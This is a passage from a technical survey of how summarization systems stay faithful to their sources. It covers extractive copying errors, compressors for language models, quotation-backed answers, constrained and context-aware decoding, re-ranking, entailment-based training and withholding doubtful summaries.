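The best single sentence for another XSum article, about a manager's resignation from Sunderland football club, says that Newcastle are the only team below "them" in the league table. A reader who sees only that sentence cannot tell who "they" are. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, measured how often copying causes problems like this. They ran 16 extractive systems on 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles, which gave 1,600 summaries. Two annotators read each summary alongside its article and looked for five kinds of problem:

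| Problem | Share of summaries |
|---|---|
| A pronoun or phrase points to something different from what it meant in the article | 3.9% |
| A pronoun or phrase has nothing clear to point to | 15.4% |
| A linking word or sentence fragment connects to the wrong statement | 1.1% |
| A linking word such as "but" has nothing to connect to | 10.7% |
| The choice of sentences misleads in some other way | 4.9% |

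At least one of these problems appeared in 30.3% of the summaries. One article said that most people who try to climb Mount Everest fail, but that they leave their trash behind. The next paragraph began "That's why" and described an Indian army team's plan to collect the waste. A summarizer copied the sentence about failed climbs and then the one beginning "That's why", but left out the mention of trash between them. In the summary, the army team seems to be going up the mountain because so many climbers fail.

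Copying smaller pieces made such errors more likely. One system selected parts of sentences, which saves words. Its summary of the Everest article put "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash", although the climbers had died trying to reach the summit. Of the 16 systems, this one joined the most fragments to the wrong statement.

The 30.3% figure uses a much broader definition of unfaithfulness than lack of entailment. It counts summaries with a dangling "he" or an opening "But", though neither flaw contradicts the source. Only the first and third rows of the table describe statements that the article does not entail, and they cover at most 81 summaries, or 5%. Zhang, Wan and Bansal cite an earlier finding that about 30% of abstractive summaries of the same kind of article were not entailed by it. The systems and annotators differed, but copying seems to have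 removed most outright errors. Whether the remaining problems count as unfaithful depends on the definition. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) treats a pronoun with no clear referent as a source of ambiguity, a separate category between faithful and unfaithful.

The simplest system, which copies the first three sentences of the article, caused the fewest problems because each sentence stays in context. The two systems with the most problems chose sentences or fragments by their overlap with the reference, often from the middle of the article. Copying the opening sentences works well for CNN stories but not for XSum, whose articles are missing their original opening.

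Standard checks mostly missed these problems. Zhang, Wan and Bansal compared five automatic scores with the number of problem types that annotators had found in each summary. The correlation was 0.37 for BERTScore computed against the article, 0.17 for QuestEval, 0.11 for an entailment classifier called FactCC, 0.05 for a checker of grammatical relations, and about zero for ROUGE-2. A check that takes one summary sentence at a time can be expected to miss such problems, since a copied sentence always appears in the source.

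The researchers built their own metric, ExtEval, which reached 0.54. It groups mentions of the same person or thing in the article and, separately, in the summary, then flags any mention that changes groups. It also flags linking words whose neighbouring sentence is missing, and checks whether the summary's tone differs from the article's. Part of its lead comes from having components that match the annotators' categories. Of the 32 references it flagged as wrong, 28 were wrong, but it found fewer than half of the wrong references that people had marked. Replacing the faulty phrase with the name it stood for in the article repaired 16 of the 28. This repair adds words and moves the summary slightly back towards abstractive summarization.

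### How a copied text can count as hallucinated

Many current systems shorten text for another program. A question-answering system might retrieve 30 documents and compress them before a language model reads them, which saves time and money. *EFFCOMP* (Tungsununtham, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2026) presents an extractive compressor for this purpose. It ranks the documents by relevance to the question and keeps the top ten. A small model then reads all the sentences in those ten together and labels each one "keep" or "drop".

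The researchers compared it with two abstractive compressors, Recomp and CompAct, on 7,405 questions. Three language models judged whether the original documents entailed each compressed text, and texts judged not entailed counted as hallucinations. The table gives the percentage of texts that each judge marked as hallucinated.

| Judge | EffComp (copied sentences) | CompAct (rewritten) | Recomp (rewritten) |
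|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 14 | 19 | 54 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 38 | 49 | 56 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 23 | 33 | 50 |
| Average | 25 | 34 | 53 |

A text made entirely of copied sentences should have almost no hallucinations, so the 25% needs explaining. Some cases may be real errors of context, like the Everest ones. Others may come from dangling pronouns, since it is unclear whether the documents entail a statement about an unnamed "he". But the judges were all small models that had to compare each text with a very long source, and they probably missed the matching sentence in many cases. Their verdicts on the same texts varied widely. GPT-4.1 nano labeled 38% of the copied texts as contradicting their source documents, which is hard to believe.

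The copied texts therefore give a rough estimate of the false alarm rate. If none of them contained a real error, the judges' false alarm rate was 25%. If that rate was the same for every method and the judges caught every real error, a method with a share o of its texts marked as hallucinated would have a true rate of (o − 0.25) / 0.75. That gives about 12% for CompAct and 37% for Recomp. These assumptions are crude, partly because Recomp shortened its documents about three times as much as EffComp did, so the ranking of the three methods is more believable than the percentages.

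One of the paper's examples is a question about the director of a 1994 film with the actor Ben Stein. Recomp wrote that Stein had appeared in *The Shadow*, directed by Russell Mulcahy, and the answering model gave the wrong name. EffComp kept one sentence about the roles for which "he" is best known, including one in *The Mask*, and a second sentence naming that film's director, Charles Russell. The model answered correctly because it could tell from the question who "he" was. A person who received the same text as a summary would not have known.

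### Text for a model and text for a reader

This difference comes from how developers train compressors. EffComp's selector first learned to keep sentences that contain the answer. It then learned from a reward that depends on whether the model answered correctly and how short the compressed text is, but not on whether a person could follow the text. If τ is the compressed length divided by the original length, the reward is 0.95 + 0.05(1 − τ) for a right answer and −0.05(1 − τ) for a wrong one. Cutting the documents to a tenth of their length earns 0.995 for a right answer and −0.045 for a wrong one, while cutting them to half earns 0.975 or −0.025.

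EffComp works well for question answering. On one set of questions, the model answered 36.3% correctly from text about a fortieth of the original length, and 34.6% correctly from all the documents. But EffComp did not consistently beat other compressors when a model had to summarize the shortened documents.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a similar test in *BRIEF-PRO* to build training data for a compressor that rewrites text. They remove sentences from the beginning and end of each document if doing so makes the model more likely to answer correctly. If the question were how much the drug in the asthma trial cut attacks, this test could discard the sentence about smokers. That would suit the question but not a doctor who wants to know what the trial found. When a large model answered the questions, their compressor shortened the text 32-fold and improved answers by 4.67% on average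 over a method that shortened it ninefold by deleting tokens.

For compression below the sentence level, Zhang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *SCOPE*, argue for rewriting, because deleting single words breaks a text's coherence. They split a prompt into passages and have a small summarization model rewrite each one, shortening the least relevant passages most. When GPT-4o mini summarized scientific papers from prompts cut to a fifth of their length, its summaries scored 20.2 on ROUGE-L, compared with 17.5 to 19.1 after word deletion and 21.9 from the full papers. These scores measure overlap with reference summaries, not whether the rewritten prompts were faithful.

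### Quoting first and rewriting afterwards

A summary's word limit does not apply to evidence that readers can open separately. Some systems therefore select source passages and write from them, or attach an exact quotation to each claim. *RAGSmith* (2025) traces the idea to question-answering systems such as GopherCite, whose developers trained it to quote its sources and to abstain when the evidence was insufficient.

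Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, measured what readers gain and lose as answers move from copying to rewriting. GPT-4 first answered each question mostly in quotations, which made up 82% of the words. It then wrote a paraphrase, a condensed version meant to contain nothing beyond the quotations, and a freer version with added information. Crowd workers judged the answers to 480 questions.

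When answers started from quotations, their citations stayed relevant even after heavy rewriting, and between 95% and 100% of them supported at least one claim in their sentence. In the more heavily rewritten versions, a smaller share of sentences had support for every claim. When GPT-4 wrote an answer without sources and another program looked for citations afterwards, only 43.4% of sentences had support for every claim. For Google's Gemini app, tested in 2024, the figure was 15%.

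The gains in readability were large, and ratings of how useful an answer was rose by as much as 200% from raw source snippets to the freest answers. When one question asked whether the directors of two films came from the same country, the quoted answer used four quotations, about 50 words in all, and didn't include a yes or no. The condensed version began with "No" and gave the two nationalities in 22 words. But condensed sentences took longer to check, because each drew on 1.9 citations on average, compared with 1.2 for quoted ones. Even plain paraphrases took over 40% longer to check than quotations.

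Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models more strictly in *Verifiable by Construction*. Fourteen models answered 222 questions from medical guidelines and had to attach an exact quotation to every claim. A program checked whether each quotation was in the source. A language model, which agreed well with human annotators, judged whether the quotation supported the whole claim. The figures below are percentages of each model's claims.

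| Model | Has an exact quotation | Quotation fully supports the claim | Including support found elsewhere in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |

Most of the models could copy accurately, but many quoted too little. For example, Claude Opus 5 advised starting low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy, but its quotation covered the aspirin but not the 12 weeks. Details that its quotations didn't cover made up 347 of its 401 shortfalls. In another 40, it made a recommendation stronger than the guideline did, for instance by changing "should" to "must".

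The last column includes claims whose missing evidence a language model found in the sections the answering model had read. Most of the additions were therefore faithful to the source, though a reader could not confirm them from the quotation. Claude Opus 5 scored low mainly because its quotations left out supporting evidence. The remaining 15% of its claims may include real errors, but the search covered only claims with unsupported additions, so 15% is not a hallucination rate.

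Longer sentences were less likely to have full support, which suggests that short, single-claim summaries would suit this design. Length did not explain all the differences between models, since GPT-5.4 beat both larger Claude models at every sentence length. Instructing the models to quote support for every point of a claim helped most of them, but a gap remained. The questions were also easy in one respect, because GPT-4o mini wrote them from passages of the guidelines, which therefore contained the answers.

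*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares deleting unsupported claims, replacing them with a sentence from the source, and rewriting them, across 916 answers. Rewriting lowered the share of answers marked as hallucinated by 28 percentage points according to one judge model, 21 according to another, and less than two according to a third. Deletion alone left fewer hallucinations than rewriting according to all three, but it also removed the true part of claims that were only partly wrong. In one case, the copying method replaced an unsupported remark about a restaurant's ambiance with a sentence about its menu, which was faithful to the source but didn't address the ambiance.

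## Whether constrained decoding and re-ranking help

Besides correcting unsupported claims in a finished summary, developers can change how the model chooses its words, or generate several summaries and keep the best-supported one. Most tests of these methods used XSum, where unsupported details are common enough for an improvement to show. A gain may again come from copying more of the article, or from grading a method with the same metric that guided it.

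### Ordinary beam search

Beam search keeps a set of partial summaries, called the beam. It scores each summary by adding up the log probabilities of its words, and outputs the finished summary with the highest score, usually after adjusting for length. Like the training objective, this score does not depend on whether the article supports a word.

Beam search can favour a guess over an omission. In *Don't Say What You Don't Know*, King, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked at 43 XSum summaries of football transfers. All gave the player's full name, and 88% gave his position. If a new article does not mention the position, a model trained on such summaries might give "midfielder" a probability of 35% and leave the position out with a probability of 12%. Beam search then writes "midfielder", even though the guess is more likely wrong than right by the model's own probabilities.

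Searching more widely does not solve the faithfulness problem. In *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023) had crowd workers rate BART's summaries of 200 XSum articles. When the model took the most probable word at each step, 45% of the summaries had no factual error. The rate was 43.5% for beam search keeping ten partial summaries at each step, and 32% for sampling. As the beam grew, it contained summaries that did better on automatic checks, but the one beam search selected hardly improved.

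### Requiring words from the article

One way to change the search is to require certain words. *Constrained Abstractive Summarization* (Mao, Ren and colleagues, 2020) uses a separate model to pick key phrases from the article, then requires up to three that the ordinary summary left out. The decoder reserves places in the beam for partial summaries that already contain some of these phrases and tries to add the missing ones at each step. A summary cannot end until it has all of them. The summarizer needs no retraining.

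Three annotators compared 50 summaries written with constraints to 50 without them. The constrained summary was better in 34% of cases (17), worse in 14% (7) and about the same in the rest. If the methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about 6% of the time. A constrained summary could also win by adding information that the reference supported, so the comparison did not measure faithfulness alone. An automatic measure of support on XSum rose only from 72.3 to 73.0.

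The extra time increases with the beam size. On one graphics card, the time to summarize the XSum test articles rose from 25 to 33 minutes with a beam of five, and from two and a half to ten hours with a beam of 50.

Forcing the decoder to include a name does not prevent the model from using it wrongly, because the decoder checks only that the name appears. One XSum article covered a trip to Australia and New Zealand by Prince Charles and his wife Camilla. Without the constraint, the summary called her the Duchess of Cornwall. When the decoder had to include "camilla", the model failed to connect the name with the title and wrote that the couple would travel for the first time "since their son camilla was born in november".

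A constraint can also correct one detail and leave a second one wrong. In another example, requiring the word "three" corrected the number of attackers in a story about an assault. The summary still placed the attack in Glasgow, while the journalist's sentence placed it in Edinburgh. Mao and colleagues nevertheless list the result as consistent.

Human editors could supply better constraints than a program. To simulate an editor, the researchers took a four-word phrase from the journalist's reference sentence and required the model to include it in the summary. With a beam of 50, ROUGE-2 rose from 16.5 to 30.3. But ROUGE measures overlap with that same sentence, and adding the phrase to the end of the ordinary summary gave 26.1. About 70% of the gain therefore came from including words from the reference.

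### Rejecting unsupported words

King and colleagues took the opposite approach with a decoder called PINOCCHIO, which bans words that the source does not seem to support. It works as follows:

1. The decoder looks at the most probable continuations, twice as many as the beam holds.
2. It applies eight yes/no tests to each new word. A word can pass because the model is confident, because it resembles the part of the source the model is attending to, or because it is very common, like "the".
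3. It bans any word that fails all eight tests.
4. If no words remain, it deletes the last word of every partial summary and tries another route.
5. After too many steps back, it gives up and returns no summary.

In one article, police in Northern Ireland described some tablets as unidentified. BART's summary called them ecstasy, while PINOCCHIO's called them an "unidentified" drug.

Human annotators found 81 of 282 ordinary BART summaries (28.7%) fully consistent with the source, compared with 89 of the 211 summaries that PINOCCHIO produced (42.2%). PINOCCHIO therefore produced about eight more fully consistent summaries and about 79 fewer flawed ones, but it left 71 articles without a summary.

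The average consistency rating rose from 3.91 out of five for BART to 4.19 for PINOCCHIO. BART's summaries of the articles that PINOCCHIO skipped scored 0.44 below BART's average, which implies that BART averaged about 4.06 on the remaining articles. Roughly half of the rise came from skipping difficult articles and half from different wording. Some of the gain from wording may be due to copying, since a copied word easily passes the test of resembling the source.

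PINOCCHIO's summaries were slightly less fluent, at 4.65 compared with 4.79. The decoder skipped 26% of articles in the XSum test set and 60% on a harder task, describing scientific concepts from research papers. King and colleagues set the thresholds by hand after looking at about 20 examples from each dataset. In early tests, the settings for BART did not work for another summarizer, PEGASUS.

### Subtracting the model's expectations

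PINOCCHIO either allows a word or bans it. A gentler method lowers the score of words that the model would have expected without reading the article. Before a model produces probabilities, it gives each possible next word a score called a logit. Raising a word's logit by 1 multiplies its odds by about 2.7. Context-aware decoding, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced, computes each logit twice, once with the source and once without it, and combines them:

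adjusted score = (1 + α) × logit with the source − α × logit without the source

The setting α controls the strength of the adjustment, and 0 gives ordinary decoding. For summaries, Shi and colleagues used 0.5. Here is an example with two candidate words:

| Word | Logit with the source | Logit without the source | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.75 |
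| B | 2.2 | 2.5 | 1.5 × 2.2 − 0.5 × 2.5 = 2.05 |

Ordinary decoding slightly favours word B over word A. But B is likely even without the source, while the source makes A much more likely, so context-aware decoding ranks A first. If these were the only two words, A's probability would rise from 45% to 67%. In its summary of an XSum article about the death of the Irish actor Lally, ordinary decoding invented the first name Pat and an age of 82. Context-aware decoding produced neither.

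Shi and colleagues tested eight models, and the automatic scores of all eight improved on XSum. The table shows four of the models. FactKB is an automatic factuality score, and the last two columns show how well the summary's words match the article in meaning.

| Model | FactKB, ordinary | FactKB, context-aware | Match with article, ordinary | Match with article, context-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
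| GPT-Neo, 20 billion parameters | 42.2 | 63.3 | 85.7 | 90.6 |
| OPT, 13 billion | 47.2 | 64.9 | 85.2 | 87.5 |
| LLaMA, 30 billion | 47.7 | 66.4 | 87.1 | 90.3 |
| FLAN-T5, 11 billion | 29.8 | 35.0 | 88.3 | 88.8 |

There are reasons for some caution about the large gains. Scoring summaries by how well they match the article's words rewards copying, and the method favours words that the article makes more likely, many of which come from the article. The comparison was also with sampling, which produced the most errors in the test by Wan and colleagues. FLAN-T5 gained much less than the other models, and it was the only one with extra training in following instructions, as current chat models have. The method probably does little against intrinsic errors such as mixed-up names, since the article makes both names more likely.

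Yang and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B on 7,000-token sources to test a variant that adapts the strength of the adjustment. Faithfulness rose by two to eight points in each of the first four fifths of the summaries but stayed at 0.64 in the last fifth, so the method did not fix the weak endings of long summaries.

van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, make a similar subtraction only where the model is uncertain. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many words. In the XSum summaries that Maynez and colleagues had annotated, the entropy of the BART model was 3.1 on average at the first word of a hallucination and 2.4 at words that were not hallucinated. Their score for the next word y is:

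log p(y | summary so far, source) − λ × log p(y | summary so far)

The second term applies only when the entropy reaches a threshold. The term's probability comes from a separate language model that does not see the source, and λ sets its weight. Subtracting the term everywhere lowered ROUGE-L by 3.1%, compared with 1.0% when subtracting it only under uncertainty.

The effect on faithfulness was very small. BART's score from a hallucination detector trained for XSum rose from 0.126 to 0.128, while its score from FactCC, a checker trained on other news, fell from 0.232 to 0.227. The researchers reasonably trust the first result more, but a change of 0.002 hardly matters. A test on human-annotated summaries suggests why the effect was so small. The subtraction lowered BART's scores for hallucinated and non-hallucinated words by the same average amount, 0.07, and only the first word of a hallucination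 had a larger drop, 0.13.

Chae, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information*, compare each word's probability with its probability within the article's topic. They suspect that the topic prompts the model to write whatever is typical of it, which would explain guesses such as "midfielder". They report better faithfulness on XSum. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) tries to keep such adjustments from spoiling outputs that were already good, and *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026) proposes another way of contrasting a model's predictions.

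### Choosing among finished summaries

Re-ranking leaves the decoder unchanged and uses a check to pick one of several generated summaries. Maynez and colleagues took four systems' summaries of each of their 500 XSum articles and chose the one that their entailment classifier rated most likely to follow from the article. They then trained the classifier further on their annotators' faithfulness labels and tested it on articles it had not seen.

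| Choice of summary | Faithful | Faithful or true | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always BertS2S, the best single system | 26.9% | 34.7% | 38.42 |
| Highest entailment score | 31.5% | 38.6% | 35.93 |
| Highest score after further training | 31.7% | 38.8% | 37.31 |

Human annotators had judged these summaries, so the classifier was not used to evaluate its own choices. The gain of 4.6 points is 23 summaries out of 500. If the four systems had made errors independently, at least one of their summaries would have been faithful for about 66% of the articles. The result was far lower, partly because the classifier made mistakes and partly because the systems tend to fail on the same articles, those that lost facts when their opening sentence was removed. The study does not report whether the chosen summaries copied more from the articles.

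Wan and colleagues re-ranked the ten candidates from beam search with a weighted combination of four checks, setting the weights from human judgments. They also tried a method called lookahead, which applies a check while the model is still writing. For each promising next word, the model finishes the summary, and the check compares the finished text with the article. The score is:

log-probability of the partial summary + w × faithfulness of the finished summary

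Suppose the partial summary has a log-probability of −0.5 if the next word is "World" and −0.9 if it is "British". If the finished summaries score 0.2 and 0.9 for faithfulness and w is 1, the totals are −0.3 and 0.0, so the decoder picks "British". Lookahead can therefore reach summaries that ordinary beam search would drop, while re-ranking can choose only among the summaries that beam search kept.

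Crowd workers judged the results for 200 XSum articles. A method's informativeness score is the percentage of times they picked its summary as the most informative of five, minus the percentage of times they picked it as the least.

| Method | Major error | No error | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 44.5% | 43.5% | 1.8 |
| Beam search with re-ranking | 36.5% | 49.5% | 1.0 |
| Beam search with lookahead | 31.5% | 56.5% | 17.7 |

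Re-ranking's gain of only 12 summaries could be due to chance, but lookahead's 13-point gain is harder to explain that way. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, neither method had much room to help because 98% of ordinary summaries already had no errors.

The automatic scores gave a different ranking. Re-ranking raised the FactCC score from 23 to 40, but FactCC was one of the four checks used to choose the summaries. Lookahead did not use FactCC and left the score at 23, even though people found its summaries more faithful.

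Lookahead made the summaries about 7% less abstractive. In an earlier experiment, Dreyer and colleagues rewarded BART for copying. On XSum, one setting cut abstractiveness by about 8% and raised the share of supported sentences by six points. Lookahead gained 13 points with a similar cut, so perhaps half of its gain comes from something other than copying. This is a rough estimate because the two studies used different raters.

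Lookahead is also slow, because the model writes many full summaries and discards nearly all of them. It took 3 seconds per summary, compared with 0.77 for re-ranking and 0.39 for taking the most probable word at each step. Wan and colleagues reduced this to 0.49 seconds by training a new model on the summaries lookahead produced, and the new model kept part of the gain in faithfulness.

### Using entailment as a training reward

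Developers can train a model to write summaries that pass a faithfulness check, instead of checking each summary as it is written. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) did this in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, starting with a version of Google's T5 model trained on XSum. The model wrote summaries, an entailment classifier scored them, and training made high-scoring summaries more likely. A second term in the reward penalized the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, since it could otherwise learn to copy sentences or write something vague.

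Eleven trained raters judged summaries of 100 articles, with three raters for each summary. The table compares the original model with the version that had the weaker penalty.

| Measure | Original | Trained with entailment reward |
|---|---|---|
| Entailed, according to the classifier that gave the reward | 63.9% | 94.7% |
| Question-answering check | 41.1 | 54.8 |
| Supported by the article, according to people | 27.3% | 56.6% |
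| Covers the important points, according to people | 61.6% | 78.0% |
| ROUGE-2 | 22.8 | 20.0 |
| Share of words taken from the article | 68.9% | 75.0% |
| Average length in words | 21.7 | 17.7 |

The first row is nearly worthless as evidence, because the model was trained to write summaries that the classifier would score highly. But human raters, who had no part in the training, found twice as many summaries supported. Removing from the training data any references that failed the same entailment check, as in the cleaning methods tried on XSum, raised the share that raters found supported to only 31.3%.

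The model copied more and also wrote shorter summaries. If unsupported statements occurred independently and at a constant rate per word, cutting a summary from 21.7 to 17.7 words would raise the share of summaries without errors from 27.3% to about 35%. Length can therefore account for about a quarter of the gain. The model had no instruction to be brief, but leaving out a doubtful detail is an easy way to pass an entailment check, so the training made the summaries both shorter and more faithful. With a stronger penalty for change, the summaries averaged 20.1 words, and people judged 39% of them supported.

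Rewarding entailment alone does not stop a model from leaving out too much. *SUMONE* (2026) trains a summarizer for AI agents' memory with a reward for both correctness and completeness. A model tries to reconstruct hidden parts of an agent's history from the summary. A language model judges how much of the reconstruction is correct and how much of the original it recovers, and the reward is the sum of these two scores minus a penalty for length. An invented detail in the summary lowers this reward only if it affects the reconstruction, so the reward measures usefulness more directly than faithfulness.

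### Checking and revising drafts

Context-aware decoding and lookahead need the model's scores for its possible next words, which are unavailable for many commercial models. Re-ranking can still be used with these models because it needs only several finished drafts and a separate check. In the study of financial summaries, choosing the better supported of two drafts changed slightly fewer investment decisions than using a single draft.

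Another option is to have a model correct its draft. *AgenticSum* (Piya and Beheshti, 2026) does this for clinical notes. It first shortens the note to its highest-ranked sentences, then drafts a summary. It flags a summary sentence if a language model finds no support for it in the full note, or if the model that wrote it put little attention weight on the source. A model then rewrites the flagged sentences, and the cycle repeats until the system flags no new sentences, the average attention score stops changing, or the system reaches a fixed number of rounds.

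In an online survey, 23 people compared drafts with revised summaries for three clinical cases and rated the severity of hallucination from 1 to 5, where 5 is worst. Average ratings were 3.7 to 4.1 for the drafts and 1.9 to 2.1 for the revisions. However, all three drafts already contained hallucinations, and most of the participants did not have a medical degree. In a broader test on hospital notes, a small language model rated the hallucinations at 1.88 for the full system and 2.11 for Llama 3.2, a difference of 0.23. The system was tested only with small models. Its attention check does not work with a model whose internal workings are inaccessible, although its language-model check would still work.

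The order of the steps also matters because the model that rewrites the flagged sentences receives only the shortened note. If the first step removed the evidence for a true statement, the checker may accept the statement, but the rewriter cannot add facts from the removed sentences.

Changing the prompt is easier, but the evidence that it helps is weaker. Jaaouine and King (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*, asked six models to summarize eight abstracts about yeast biotechnology. When the prompt repeated one or two sentences from the abstract, the summaries shared more words with it, even when the sentences were chosen at random. The study measured this overlap, not unsupported claims, so it may show only that the models copied the repeated sentences.

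Extracting sentences before rewriting them has somewhat better support. *GenerationPrograms* (2025) measured faithfulness with MiniCheck and found that purely extractive summaries of retrieved documents were the most faithful. Summaries that a model wrote from extracted sentences were almost as faithful and overlapped more with the reference answers.

### More words, or no summary

The recent evidence does not show that allowing more words reduces errors. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), several models summarized Arabic news articles and privacy policies with and without a 50-word limit. A panel of language models judged 7.20% of the unlimited summaries unfaithful, compared with 5.04% of the limited ones. One model was tested only without the limit, which could account for some of the difference.

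The panel also counted faulty summaries rather than faulty claims, and the share of faulty summaries fell by 30%. If the limit cut the number of claims by 30% too, the error rate per claim would be about the same. The source texts had 500 to 700 characters, or roughly 100 words, so a 50-word summary was about half their length, which is not extreme compression.

Allowing more words can restore missing context, as it did for the financial documents. But it can't supply a fact that the source lacks, and in that case it may be better to write nothing.

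Belem and colleagues found that general-purpose models often write something even when told to decline. A separate checker can decide when to withhold a summary instead. Suppose 50 of 1,000 one-sentence summaries are wrong, and a checker correctly identifies 80% of the wrong ones and 80% of the right ones, which is about as accurate as GPT-4o was on the XSum part of AggreFact. The checker would catch 40 wrong summaries but also flag 190 right ones.

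| | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 760 | 190 |
| Wrong | 10 | 40 |

The error rate among published summaries falls from 5% to 1.3%, but 190 of the 230 withheld summaries were fine. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the reader gets instead. A phone that cannot produce a reliable summary of a news alert can show the publisher's original alert, which takes the reader a few more seconds. An automated pipeline that needs a summary of every document has no such fallback, so someone would have to read the withheld summaries.
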